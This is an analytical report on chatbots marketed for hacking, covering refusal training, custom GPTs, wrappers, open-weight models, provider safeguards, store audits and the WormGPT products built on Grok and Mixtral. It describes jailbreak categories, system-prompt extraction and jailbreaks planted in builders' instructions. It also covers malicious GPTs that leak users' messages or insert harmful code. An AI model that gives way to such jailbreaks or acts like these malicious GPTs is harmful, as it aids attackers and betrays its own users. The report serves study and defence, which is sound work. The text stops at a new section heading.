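# Hacking GPTs built on frontier language models and the limits of refusal

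## What hacking GPTs are and which safeguards they meet

A hacking GPT is a chatbot that its maker presents as an assistant for attacking computer systems. The name comes from OpenAI's ChatGPT and the customised versions of it that OpenAI introduced in November 2023 as "GPTs". People now also use the name for chatbots outside OpenAI's platform, including products like WormGPT on underground forums. Some makers intend their chatbots for security professionals and students, while others advertise to criminals.

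Most makers of hacking GPTs don't train their own language model but start from a base model (the trained language model that a chatbot runs on) produced by someone else. The base model's developer has usually trained it to refuse requests for help with crime, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can add further checks. How a hacking GPT is built largely determines which of these protections it has to get past.

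### How a model comes to refuse

A language model produces text by predicting, a fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, which includes plenty about computer security, and this first stage of training does little to stop it from sharing that material. Developers add restraint afterwards. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. If the judges consistently prefer answers that politely decline to write malware over answers that supply it, the model learns to decline, and this trained behaviour is called a refusal. A false refusal occurs when the model declines a legitimate request. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

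The model refuses out of a tendency learned from examples, not by checking a list of forbidden questions, and this tendency may fail on a request that looks unlike those examples. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can never cover every situation that comes up in real use. One response is to train on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes such training against jailbreaks.

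For years developers trained models either to help fully or to refuse outright. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains why OpenAI abandoned that approach: in fields like cybersecurity, a general answer can be safe while a detailed, ready-to-use answer to the same question helps an attacker. Since GPT-5 the company has trained for what it calls safe completions. The training scores the safety of the answer instead of classifying the user's intent as allowed or forbidden, so the model can explain a subject in outline and leave out the operational detail. OpenAI reported safer behaviour on such requests and more helpful answers overall. The change also complicates measurement, because anyone who counts refusals has to decide how to classify a partial answer.

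### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt contains the builder's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's messages. The builder might tell the chatbot to act as a cybersecurity specialist and give explanations that a novice could follow. Writing a system prompt takes minutes and doesn't involve training the model.

OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions from OpenAI, then those from the application's builder, then those from the user. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, a model should follow builders and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safe completion. A builder can therefore change defaults such as tone and format, but no system prompt should override the hard rules, which cover things like serious physical harm and breaking the law.

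OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match this intention. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model reads everything the user types in the context of the builder's prompt, which might unintentionally weaken refusals. There is some reason to expect a modest effect. When OpenAI tried to make an earlier model less flattering, it found that system prompts were easy to change but had less effect than further training. Flattery is very different from malware, though, so only tests on actual hacking GPTs can show how much a prompt changes their refusals.

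### The parts of a custom GPT

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured for a purpose without retraining the model. OpenAI is now retiring the format in favour of plugins, but much of the research on hacking GPTs concerns it. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a help page, a builder can supply:

- instructions, which serve as the system prompt;
- conversation starters, which are sample requests for the user to click on;
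- knowledge, meaning uploaded files that the chatbot can consult;
- capabilities, such as web search or image generation;
- connections to outside services, either through ready-made apps or through "actions" that the builder defines.

Building a custom GPT does not change the underlying model. Rodriguez and colleagues stress that every custom GPT inherits that model's abilities and safety training. Adding files and tools can still extend what the chatbot does. With a reference manual, it can look up things the model never learned, and with a connection to an outside program, it can do things the model cannot do alone. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it moves the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one, so a custom GPT may start to refuse more or fewer requests even though its builder has changed nothing.

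People outside OpenAI generally cannot inspect a GPT's instructions, files or actions. The GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue, shows a name, a description and some usage figures, so researchers have to infer the rest from the GPT's answers.

### Three ways to build one

The easiest way to build a hacking GPT is to configure it on a provider's platform, for example as a custom GPT. The builder doesn't need to program, and users sign in with their own ChatGPT accounts. Conversations run inside OpenAI's system, and the builder cannot read them.

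A wrapper is a service, such as a website or a bot in a messaging app, that passes users' messages to another company's model and usually adds its own system prompt. Building one takes some programming, because it reaches the model through an API, the interface that providers offer to other people's software. Users need no account with the provider and may not know which model is answering them. The operator can read everything they type. The provider may see hundreds of the operator's customers as a single account.

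The remaining way is to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The builder has to own or rent suitable hardware but doesn't need any provider's permission, and can also change the model's built-in refusals. Rodriguez and colleagues review earlier studies which found that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. Removing the refusals is presumably easier for someone who sets out to do it.

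To a customer all of these look alike, since each is a chat window with a menacing name above it.

### The safeguards, in order

A provider's usage policy sets out what people may use its services for, but a model may well answer a request that the policy forbids. Enforcement depends on the safeguards in the table below, which are listed in the order they apply, starting when the chatbot is published.

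| Safeguard | Who runs it | What information it has | Custom GPT | Wrapper | Open-weight model on the builder's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store review | The platform | The GPT as configured, before wider sharing | Yes, if the builder shares it | No | No |
| Refusal | The model's developer, through training | The current conversation, including the system prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone trains it away |
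| Misuse classifiers | The provider | Requests and answers, sometimes the model's internal activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account monitoring and bans | The provider | An account's behaviour over time | Yes, for each user | Yes, but often only for the operator as a whole | No |
| Identity checks | The provider | Payment details, web domains, identity documents | For publishing, and for special access | For the operator | No |

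The details that follow are OpenAI's. Other commercial providers arrange things differently.

OpenAI's store review applies when a builder shares a GPT. *Introducing the GPT Store*, published when the store opened, described the review as partly human and partly automated. OpenAI's current help page, *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, mentions automatic policy checks before a GPT goes to a wider audience. A builder whose GPT fails can edit it, may be able to appeal, or can keep using it privately. The review therefore limits how far a hacking GPT spreads but does very little to stop someone from building one for private use.

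Refusal is the only safeguard in the table that stays with the model on all three routes. It also relies on the least information, because the model works from the current interaction and, according to OpenAI, "rarely knows the user's full situation". OpenAI has begun to compensate by tying refusals to accounts. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company judges to be higher risk, under which the model refuses a broader range of security requests. That setting has no effect on a copy of a model that someone runs on their own computer.

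Misuse classifiers are separate programs that check requests or answers and flag or block suspected misuse. For Astra, OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a message is related to cybersecurity or to biology and chemistry. If it is, a slower, specially trained model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another kind of classifier monitors the numerical activity inside the model while it writes. If that activity suggests the answer will be harmful, the system stops sending text to the user until a further check clears or blocks the answer.

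OpenAI ran one set of its published jailbreak tests on Astra with these production safeguards switched off, and its system card notes that such tests measure a single layer of protection. The resulting refusal rates therefore probably understate the obstacles to misusing a custom GPT or a wrapper. An open-weight model on private hardware may have no other layer.

Account monitoring addresses a weakness in all checks on single messages. A person can split an attack into steps that are each acceptable alone and spread them over several conversations or accounts. OpenAI lists this tactic among the threats it plans for. When an account crosses a risk threshold, the company may examine it more closely, block its requests more strictly, restrict its access to advanced security capabilities, or ban it.

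A wrapper's customers all use the model through the operator's account, so suspending that account cuts off everyone. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for software developers, describes a partial remedy for models with high security capabilities. The operator can attach a distinct identifier to each customer's messages, which lets OpenAI suspend that customer alone. Without identifiers, suspicious traffic can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation's access temporarily. Honest operators have every reason to supply identifiers. Someone selling a hacking chatbot has less reason, although without identifiers one careless customer may get the service shut down for everyone.

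Identity checks fit the order least well because some happen before any request. A builder who wants to publish in the store may have to confirm billing details or ownership of a web domain. API customers may also face a check, but an analyst in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) noted that it verifies the organisation, not the individual users behind it. The most thorough checks are for verified access, in which a provider confirms security professionals' identities before giving them more permissive models. Individuals who apply to OpenAI's programme go through a government ID check, and since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI forbids members to resell this access or pass it on to outside customers,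 so members who follow the terms cannot offer a wrapper around it.

### Why the same request can be innocent or criminal

A black hat is a hacker who breaks into systems without permission, for profit or to do damage. In penetration testing, the owner of a system hires someone to attack it and report its weaknesses. Black hats and penetration testers use many of the same techniques, and often the same software.

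A request for help scanning a network for open services would read the same whether or not the scan was authorized. In such a scan, a program contacts each machine on the network and records what responds, such as a web server, a file store, or a printer. Administrators routinely scan their own networks, and a penetration tester with a signed contract may scan a client's network at the start of a job. Scanning a stranger's network may be a crime, depending on the country and the circumstances.

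This makes it a dual-use request, one that serves a defender and an attacker equally well. OpenAI prohibits dual-use security work when the person acts with malicious intent, has no authorisation, or exceeds the authorisation given. These conditions depend on facts outside the text. A user can claim to have permission, and a system prompt can claim it for every user at once, but the model has no contract to check. A model that accepts such claims will help attackers who lie, while one that disregards them will repeatedly refuse legitimate testers.

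Safe completions ease the problem when an outline is enough, but penetration testers often need the details. Identity checks help more because they attach a name and a history to the request. However, the provider still can't tell from an ID whether the person has permission to test a particular target. OpenAI leaves users responsible for making sure they do.

### Chatbots that attack their own users

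Some malicious GPTs target their own users. In *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024) built several to demonstrate the danger. One appeared to offer psychological help but sent users' messages to an outside server through an action, despite OpenAI's assurance that builders do not see conversations. Others offered programming help but inserted security holes or destructive commands into the code.

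OpenAI's checks flagged and removed some of the researchers' malicious GPTs, but the researchers got around many of the defences. They then gave ChatGPT the instructions, files and actions of these GPTs and asked it to look for anything harmful. It identified the attack every time, which suggests that a review with access to the configuration could catch many malicious GPTs, at least when their builders haven't tried to disguise the attack.

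In these cases the user is the victim and would be glad of a refusal, whereas the user of a hacking GPT wants the harmful answer and the victim is someone else, so warnings to the user achieve little. The user of a hacking GPT can also be a victim, since a person who buys a chatbot from a criminal is trusting that criminal with every message.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Auditors of the GPT Store ask many custom GPTs similar questions and judge the answers. These audits can show that ordinary users can get forbidden answers, but they are less informative about how often this happens. Rodriguez and colleagues class a GPT as non-compliant after a single violating answer, because they want to know whether a violation can happen at all. To find out whether the builder or the base model is responsible, an auditor has to ask the base model the questions too. An answer that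 breaks a policy may also be useless to an attacker, and these audits do not test whether it works.

Security firms examine individual products, often ones that ordinary researchers never get to use. By testing a product, they can show that it exists, what it produced during the test, and sometimes which base model it runs on. But the firms choose which products to examine, and many sell protection against the threat they describe. Studies of the underground market cover far more products and are good evidence of what sellers offer and charge, but an advertisement is weak evidence that a product works.

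A chatbot's uplift to attackers is how much better they do at a task with it than with what they would otherwise have used. Measuring this requires an experiment with a comparison group, and the result holds only for the tasks, people and models tested. Tests of refusal don't measure uplift, because a model can answer every question and still add nothing to what a search engine would have found.

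AI companies' own records show real misuse that outsiders cannot observe. Their disclosures can prove that a particular group used a particular model for a particular purpose, but they cover only the misuse that a company detected and chose to publish. Companies have no such records for open-weight models running on someone else's machines.

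## Audits of custom GPTs in OpenAI's store

Researchers began auditing the GPT Store within months of its opening in January 2024. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), Su and colleagues checked 1,000 GPTs and found some that offered services OpenAI's policies forbid. Later audits cover far more GPTs because they use a program to open each one, send it requests and save the answers.

Two of these automated audits included requests related to cybercrime, and their results seem hard to reconcile at first. In one, 7.4% of cybersecurity GPTs broke a rule. In the other, more than 90% of GPTs, most of them unrelated to security, wrote phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or clicking harmful links.

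### Five direct requests to each of 782 GPTs

The 7.4% figure comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who ran their tests in late November and early December 2024 and revised their paper a year later. They searched the store for GPTs in three areas (romance, cybersecurity and academic work), using five keywords for each, and found 821. After excluding GPTs that had no description or caused technical errors, they had 782.

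OpenAI's GPT-4o model read each GPT's description and wrote five requests to suit it, all of which stated openly what the user wanted. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer broke the relevant usage policy, and a single violation was enough to fail a GPT.

OpenAI's policies were worded so briefly that the people labelling answers by hand interpreted them differently, so Rodriguez and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write longer versions with examples. They reasoned that an OpenAI product was the best available guide to OpenAI's intentions. That is a reasonable guess, but it means the audit measured compliance with ChatGPT's expansion of the rules. The researchers caution against treating a failure as definitive proof of a violation.

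In total, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Romantic GPTs failed so often because OpenAI prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, so a virtual girlfriend broke the rules by doing what it was advertised to do. Because the rates differ so much between categories, the overall rate depends on the mix of GPTs the search returned.

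### Why so few cybersecurity GPTs failed

The 7.4% failure rate is little reassurance about hacking GPTs, because the test was poorly suited to measuring them. The rate covers every GPT returned by the search words "hacker", "hacking", "cybersecurity", "code" and "coding", and the last two bring in ordinary programming assistants. One of the most popular GPTs to fail, with over 100,000 chats, was called "AI Code Detector", a name that doesn't suggest a hacking tool.

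The policy clause was also narrow. It concerned other people's privacy, including password collection and unauthorised surveillance. That overlaps with what attackers do, but the clause did not cover malware and break-ins, the main uses of a hacking GPT.

The researchers had planned to use deceptive requests as well as direct ones, for example by presenting a harmful question as part of a story. They dropped the deceptive requests because human annotators couldn't agree on which answers broke the rules, which left no reliable standard for checking the automated judge. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For the paper's first version, three of the researchers each labelled the same 16 answers. Alpha was 1 for the eight answers to direct requests and −0.149, slightly worse than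 chance, for the eight answers to deceptive ones.

In preliminary runs, every GPT that had passed on direct requests still passed when deceptive ones were added. This is somewhat reassuring, but the verdicts came from the same judge, which nobody could validate on deceptive requests. Someone who wants help with an attack will probably rephrase after a refusal, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat their failure rates as a lower bound.

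Errors by the judge could instead have inflated the failure rate. In the original version of the paper, GPT-4o's verdict matched a human annotator's on 39 of 40 answers. But each GPT gave five answers, and one mistaken verdict could fail it. If every answer had the same independent chance of breaking the rule, a 7.4% failure rate would correspond to violations in only about 1.5% of answers, which is less than the 2.5% on which the judge and the annotator disagreed. A check on 40 answers is therefore too small to establish how many of the cybersecurity failures were real.

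### What happened when a request left out consent

In the cybersecurity tests, one GPT refused to help build a tool for collecting people's data without their consent, citing privacy law, but built the tool when the request didn't mention consent. It also supplied code for monitoring someone's online activity, with a disclaimer written as if the code were for a legitimate purpose, such as parental control or network administration. In the revised paper, Rodriguez and colleagues attribute most of the cybersecurity violations to GPTs treating users as authorized when the request doesn't mention permission.

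It is debatable whether these answers should count as violations. Almost every online shop collects data about its users, and a model that refused to write such software unless the user first mentioned consent would refuse many honest programmers. But the result shows that the model refused because the user said the project was improper, which a criminal has no reason to do.

### Violations that come from the base model

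Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to uncustomised ChatGPT, running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to separate the builders' influence from ChatGPT's own behaviour. Of the 782 sets of five requests, 688 ran successfully on both base models. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| | Base model failed | Base model passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT failed | 348 | 34 | 382 |
| Custom GPT passed | 14 | 292 | 306 |
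| Total | 362 | 326 | 688 |

The custom GPTs failed on 55.5% of the sets (382 of 688) and GPT-4, the base model, on 52.6% (362 of 688). GPT-4 also failed in 91% of the cases where a custom GPT failed. Results for GPT-4o were almost identical, except that it failed on 16 sets where the custom GPT did not, compared with 14 for GPT-4.

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a custom GPT and the base model would sometimes disagree even if customisation had no effect. But chance variation should produce about as many cases in which only the base model fails as cases in which only the custom GPT fails. There were 14 of the first kind and 34 of the second. If both were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred times, so customisation probably caused some violations. The difference is 20 sets, or about one in twenty of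 the custom GPTs' failures.

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could thus have obtained most of the violating responses. A research assistant GPT with over a million chats, advertised only for searching scientific papers and answering questions about documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. OpenAI's policy prohibited academic dishonesty, but OpenAI evidently hadn't trained the model to refuse that kind of request. A builder can do little about this kind of gap between policy and training.

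Builders may still be able to weaken refusals. The comparison pools three subject areas, and because so few cybersecurity GPTs failed, nearly all of the failures must come from romantic and academic ones. The total could easily hide an effect specific to hacking. Most builders in the sample also had no interest in defeating the model's safety training. Some who wanted something ChatGPT wouldn't normally do got it. Several romantic GPTs adopted explicit romantic personas or inserted links to outside services, and the base models did neither when given comparable requests.

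### Adversarial prompts and much higher rates

The figure of more than 90% comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025). They took a random 5% sample from a catalogue of 349,000 GPTs, and 14,904 of the sampled GPTs were still accessible. The paper's summary gives this number, but the researchers tested fewer. More than 10,000 of the sample were in the store's "Other" category or had no category, and they tested only 200 from each of these groups. The percentages they report fit a total of 4,648 tested GPTs. That is still a large number, given that their two accounts could send only about 100 messages every three hours, according to *Unsafe by Design?*, the version they presented at a privacy workshop in October 2025.

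The researchers tested each GPT with seven kinds of attack, most of which used prompts designed to get past its refusals. They recorded a yes or no for whether the GPT produced the prohibited output, then tried the same prompts on eight of OpenAI's base models.

| Attack | Custom GPTs that complied | Base models that complied, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 96.5% | 4 |
| Revealing the system prompt | 92.9% | 0 |
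| Phishing text | 91.2% | 0 |
| Social engineering (manipulating a specific person) | 80.1% | 0 |
| Malicious code | 69.5% | 2 |
| Reverse psychology | 51.4% | 4 |
| Persona without restrictions | 6.0% | 1 |

Only three of these attacks were attempts to get material for a cybercrime: the phishing text, the social engineering message and the malicious code. The role-play prompt was about explosives, and the reverse psychology prompt was about pirated software. Revealing the system prompt mostly harms the builder, because others can then copy the builder's instructions.

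A slightly different choice of prompts could also have produced very different rates. The role-play and persona attacks both ask the model to take on a character, yet the role-play attack worked on 96.5% of GPTs and the persona attack on 6.0%. The persona attack was a version of a jailbreak that had circulated widely for years, and OpenAI had presumably trained its models against it.

Role-play succeeded in 90.6% to 98.7% of cases, depending on the store category. The most likely explanation for such similar results across thousands of GPTs by different builders is the model they share. The rates for malicious code varied more, from 39.1% among image generators to 88.3% among programming GPTs. A programming assistant's instructions may make a request for code seem more natural, or an image generator may be worse at handling one.

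### Whether customisation made the GPTs weaker

Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that custom GPTs are more vulnerable than base models. Their phishing results seem to support this, since 91.2% of custom GPTs produced phishing text and none of the eight base models did. This appears to contradict the small effect that Rodriguez and colleagues measured.

The eight base models tested may not have included the one that most of the custom GPTs ran on. The researchers asked the GPTs that had resisted every attack, and those that had resisted none, which model they used. Those that answered named GPT-4 or, most often, GPT-4 Turbo, which was not among the base models tested. However, chatbots are unreliable sources on their own version, so these answers may be wrong.

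The persona attack gives further reason for doubt, because GPT-4 complied with it but 94% of the custom GPTs did not. If those GPTs ran on GPT-4 and customisation had only weakened them, far more should have complied. Either many of them ran on a different model, or the single result recorded for GPT-4 was unrepresentative.

The comparison over 688 sets of requests is better evidence about the effect of customisation, because it compares each custom GPT with the base model on requests written for that GPT. However, it used only direct requests. Neither experiment can show whether customisation makes more difference when a user is trying to get around a refusal. It might, for instance, if a GPT instructed to write persuasive emails handles a phishing message like any other email.

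### Why the two audits disagree

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers phrased their requests. Ogundoyin and colleagues first asked the GPTs directly for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, and the GPTs refused. When the team placed the request inside a fictional scene, 69.5% of the GPTs wrote the code.

The audits also covered different subjects, privacy in one and phishing and malware in the other. The scoring rules cannot explain the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues gave each GPT five opportunities to fail, whereas the rates in the table come from one kind of attack at a time, so the scoring rules alone would have given Rodriguez and colleagues the higher failure rate.

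Neither audit tested whether the phishing text would fool anyone or whether the keylogger would run. An attacker wouldn't have needed a hacking GPT to get the phishing text or the keylogger. If randomly selected writing aids and study helpers will produce phishing text when given the right prompt, a hacking GPT's menacing name and special system prompt add little.

### GPTs that advertised hacking or malware

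Neither audit focused on chatbots that present themselves as hacking tools. The closest evidence on those comes from *GPTRACKER*, a study by Shen, Shen and colleagues of misuse across the whole store. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, their program searched the store for 10,000 common English words, and it collected 755,297 GPTs in total. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and sample requests for signs of a prohibited purpose. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 most suspicious GPTs and kept only those that both considered misused.

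They ended up with 2,051 GPTs and classed 148 of them under malware, or about one in every 5,100 GPTs in the store. At that rate, the random sample of 4,648 that Ogundoyin and colleagues tested would have contained about one. The malware GPTs weren't especially popular either, averaging 252 interactions each. Other GPTs with hacking in their descriptions were among the 710 that the researchers classed under illegal activity.

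The count of 148 covers GPTs that advertised a purpose two reviewers considered malicious. It may include assistants meant for legitimate security work, since "pentester" and "cybersecurity" were among the most characteristic words in the malware group. It also omits any hacking GPT whose builder gave it an innocent description.

To test whether the GPTs worked as advertised, Shen and colleagues clicked on the builders' sample requests. The malware GPTs answered 83.6% of the time when they used no tools and 90.0% when they used one of ChatGPT's built-in tools, such as web browsing. GPT-4's ratings of the answers' harmfulness averaged about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. These answer rates are high, but builders choose sample requests to show a product at its best, so it is perhaps more surprising that the GPTs declined between 10% and 16% of them.

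Connections to outside services may matter for some kinds of misuse. GPTs in the illegal activity group answered 77.2% of sample requests without tools and all of them when they called an outside service. But only 49 of the study's 4,579 conversations used outside services as their only tool, and the study doesn't report the answer rate with outside services for malware. About 80% of the misused GPTs that the researchers could test held conversations without tools, relying on the model and its system prompt.

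The study didn't systematically compare the GPTs with the base model, so it can't show how many of the malware answers ordinary ChatGPT would also have given. In one case outside computer security, a GPT got past the safeguard that applied to GPT-4o and answered a question about crossing borders illegally. When the researchers extracted the GPT's hidden instructions, they found a widely known jailbreak. At least in 2024, then, a builder could put a jailbreak in the system prompt so that users didn't have to type it themselves.

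Such instructions were difficult to hide. In the tests by Ogundoyin and colleagues, 92.9% of GPTs revealed theirs. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a similar rate, nearly 90%, in a five-month study of the store's top 10,000 GPTs, according to *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025). Anyone who found a working hacking GPT could therefore probably copy its system prompt into a new one.

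### What OpenAI removed

After their audit, Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI with evidence of the violations. OpenAI replied five days later, directing them to report each GPT separately through a public form, which they considered unfeasible for so many GPTs. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs disappeared from the store. At least one of the seven was for black-hat hacking. Others simulated romantic partners, helped students cheat or gave sexual guidance to teenagers.

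Seven is far fewer than the 459 that had failed. Shen and colleagues had a different result a few months earlier, when they reported 1,804 misused GPTs on 11 September 2024. By 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone. This was the largest removal in their eight months of data, and earlier removals had been fairly steady, which suggests that the report prompted it. Many of these GPTs had been openly advertising prohibited services for months.

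The two groups had reported different kinds of GPTs, which may explain part of the contrast. A GPT with a prohibited purpose in its title is easier for a moderator to judge than a document assistant that will also write a student's essay, because the student could still get the essay from ChatGPT if the assistant were removed.

Shen and colleagues identified five builders who created new misused GPTs after their earlier ones were removed. One had put the word "jailbroken" in a GPT's title. A few days after that GPT disappeared, the builder published another with the same title, minus that word.

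More thorough screening would have been cheap. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing requests and judging answers for all 782 GPTs, or about 1.3 cents each. At that price, testing every GPT that Shen and colleagues collected would cost roughly $10,000. Deciding what counts as a failure is harder, because a simple pass mark would reject many GPTs for behaviour they share with ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues propose a better test, which is to put the same forbidden questions to the GPT and the original model and investigate if the GPT behaves worse. This would identify GPTs whose builders had deliberately weakened the model's refusals.

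### Audits since then

OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the failure rates in these studies don't describe the store as it is now. Even so, the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, a June 2026 entry in its database of AI incidents, repeats the 58.7% figure in the present tense, about a year and a half after the tests. Finding out how often current models refuse would require testing those models.

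Researchers still audit the store, but for other problems. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examined 6,233 medical GPTs as they stood between 20 and 22 January 2026. It found misuse in 54.3% of the most popular group, 48.0% of the middle group and 33.6% of the least popular. Misuse included abusive intent, privacy violations and unsafe connections to outside services. Many GPTs with these problems were evidently still passing store review, including widely used ones. The percentages can't be applied to hacking because the study used its own definition of misuse.

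*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale study of how custom GPTs expose users' data through connections to outside services. It is concerned with those users' privacy, not the safety of anyone they might attack.

There appears to be no comparable audit of hacking among the plugins that are now replacing custom GPTs. OpenAI also used the name "plugins" for an older product that custom GPTs replaced. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* cites work by Iqbal and colleagues on ChatGPT plugins, but that work covers the older product.

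## Security firms' examinations of hacking chatbots sold underground

The store audits leave out chatbots sold through underground forums, messaging apps and independent websites. Most public knowledge of these products comes from security firms. Typically, a firm's researchers get access to one product, ask it for a phishing email or malware, and try to work out which base model it runs on.

The base model determines whether anyone can shut the product down. If it is a commercial model, the provider can close the operator's account, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Sellers rarely say which model they use. Several advertise one of their own, which sounds more impressive than a rented model and doesn't alert the provider.

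### WormGPT

WormGPT went on sale by subscription on an underground forum in June 2023 as an alternative to ChatGPT for illegal work. A month later the security firm SlashNext asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". This was a researcher's impression of one email, and the firm did not measure how many employees would fall for it.

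The evidence about WormGPT's base model comes from the chatbot's maker. On 8 August 2023, Krebs on Security (2023), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, identified him as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. In an interview, Morais said that WormGPT had used GPT-J 6B since its launch and that about 200 customers had paid for it. GPT-J 6B is an open-weight model with six billion parameters, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2021.

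Morais declined to say more about where WormGPT's models came from, but he had no obvious reason to lie about GPT-J, since admitting that a paid product ran on a small, free, two-year-old model was unlikely to help sales. One customer, in a review quoted in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?*, dismissed WormGPT as an old, cheap version of ChatGPT and complained that it was just as restrictive. The complaint could mean that Morais was wrong or lying about the base model, or the customer may have run into restrictions that Morais had added.

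According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT's creator, Morais, claimed to have fine-tuned the model on confidential malicious data, with an emphasis on malware. Nobody outside the project appears to have examined that data. Morais told Krebs that anyone who tested WormGPT would see no difference from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, apart from the benefit of a large dataset.

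EleutherAI had not trained GPT-J to refuse harmful requests, so Morais had no refusals to get past, and no provider was running classifiers or monitoring accounts. The only restrictions were ones he added himself. By August he said he had blocked subjects including ransomware, financial crime and kidnapping, and was working on blocking fake-invoice emails. On the forums he was still promising malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

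WormGPT shut down on the day Krebs published his article. Its makers blamed media attention, according to *Cato CTRL Threat Research* (Simonovich, 2025), a study for the security company Cato Networks.

### Two later chatbots called WormGPT

Other sellers kept using the name. Simonovich examined two of their products. A seller called "xzin0vich" had advertised one on another underground forum in October 2024, and a seller called "keanu" had advertised the other there in February 2025. Customers used both through the messaging app Telegram. The xzin0vich channel had about 7,500 members, though people could presumably join without buying anything.

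Simonovich got access to both chatbots and asked each for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows 11 computer. Both complied. The study shows the answers in screenshots but doesn't report whether the scripts worked.

He then tried to find out what the chatbots ran on, which took more effort than getting malware out of them. He had to use jailbreak techniques on products that were already jailbroken. He got past the keanu version's restrictions and viewed the first 200 tokens (fragments of text) that the system had processed, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. The answer named Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

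A few days later Simonovich extracted the keanu chatbot's system prompt, and a few days after that he extracted a different one. The operator had apparently tried to stop the chatbot from revealing its instructions. Simonovich concluded that the product was a wrapper on Grok, with a system prompt intended to weaken Grok's refusals.

The xzin0vich chatbot's leaked instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Under further questioning, the chatbot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design. It reported that the model uses two of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token and has eight "key-value heads", which help a model use earlier parts of a text. Simonovich had "high confidence" that the product ran on Mixtral.

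### How good the evidence for Grok and Mixtral is

A chatbot's statement about which model it runs on is weak evidence. A language model can't inspect itself, so it produces whatever name its training and instructions make likely. That name may be wrong if the training data contains many conversations with other chatbots, or if an operator has told the chatbot to give a false name. If Simonovich had only asked the keanu chatbot what it was, the answer "Grok" would have done little to establish which model it ran on.

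Leaked instructions are better evidence. An operator writes them for the model, not for customers or investigators, and so has little reason to include a false name. The chatbot may still have invented the text when pressed for it. Researchers can check by extracting the instructions several times, since invented text would probably differ each time. The keanu chatbot did produce two different versions, but days apart, and an operator trying to stop a leak would have had good reason to edit the instructions in between.

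The architectural details also came from the chatbot's answers, so they are weaker evidence than outside measurements would be. A model can reliably output its number of experts only if that figure appears in its training data or prompt. The two figures, two experts per token and eight key-value heads, also match Grok-1, whose parameters xAI released in March 2024. The best evidence for Mixtral is therefore the mention of it in the instructions, and the figures add only a little.

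Simonovich also thought that the xzin0vich operator had probably fine-tuned the model on criminal material. He offered no direct evidence, and the system prompt might be enough to explain what the chatbot did.

Neither xAI nor Mistral has publicly confirmed the findings. *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, published by The Record, reports that neither company responded to repeated requests for comment. They also did not respond to emails from CyberScoop. xAI could presumably have checked its records for the leaked system prompt. Mistral would have had nothing to check if the operator was running a downloaded copy of Mixtral, but Simonovich did not establish whether this was the case.

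This difference also affects how the companies could respond. Simonovich told The Record that xAI might identify such system prompts and revoke the operators' access, though he expected a "cat-and-mouse game". Revoking access would not stop an operator running a private copy of Mixtral.

In the keanu case, Grok's refusals failed, and xAI's monitoring didn't cut the operator off while Simonovich was testing. It is less clear how much the system prompt contributed, because he didn't report sending the same requests to ordinary Grok or Mixtral, which might have written the phishing email anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues found that customisation added few violations in OpenAI's store, but unlike the keanu operator, most of the builders there weren't trying to weaken the model.

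### Xanthorox and Google's own records

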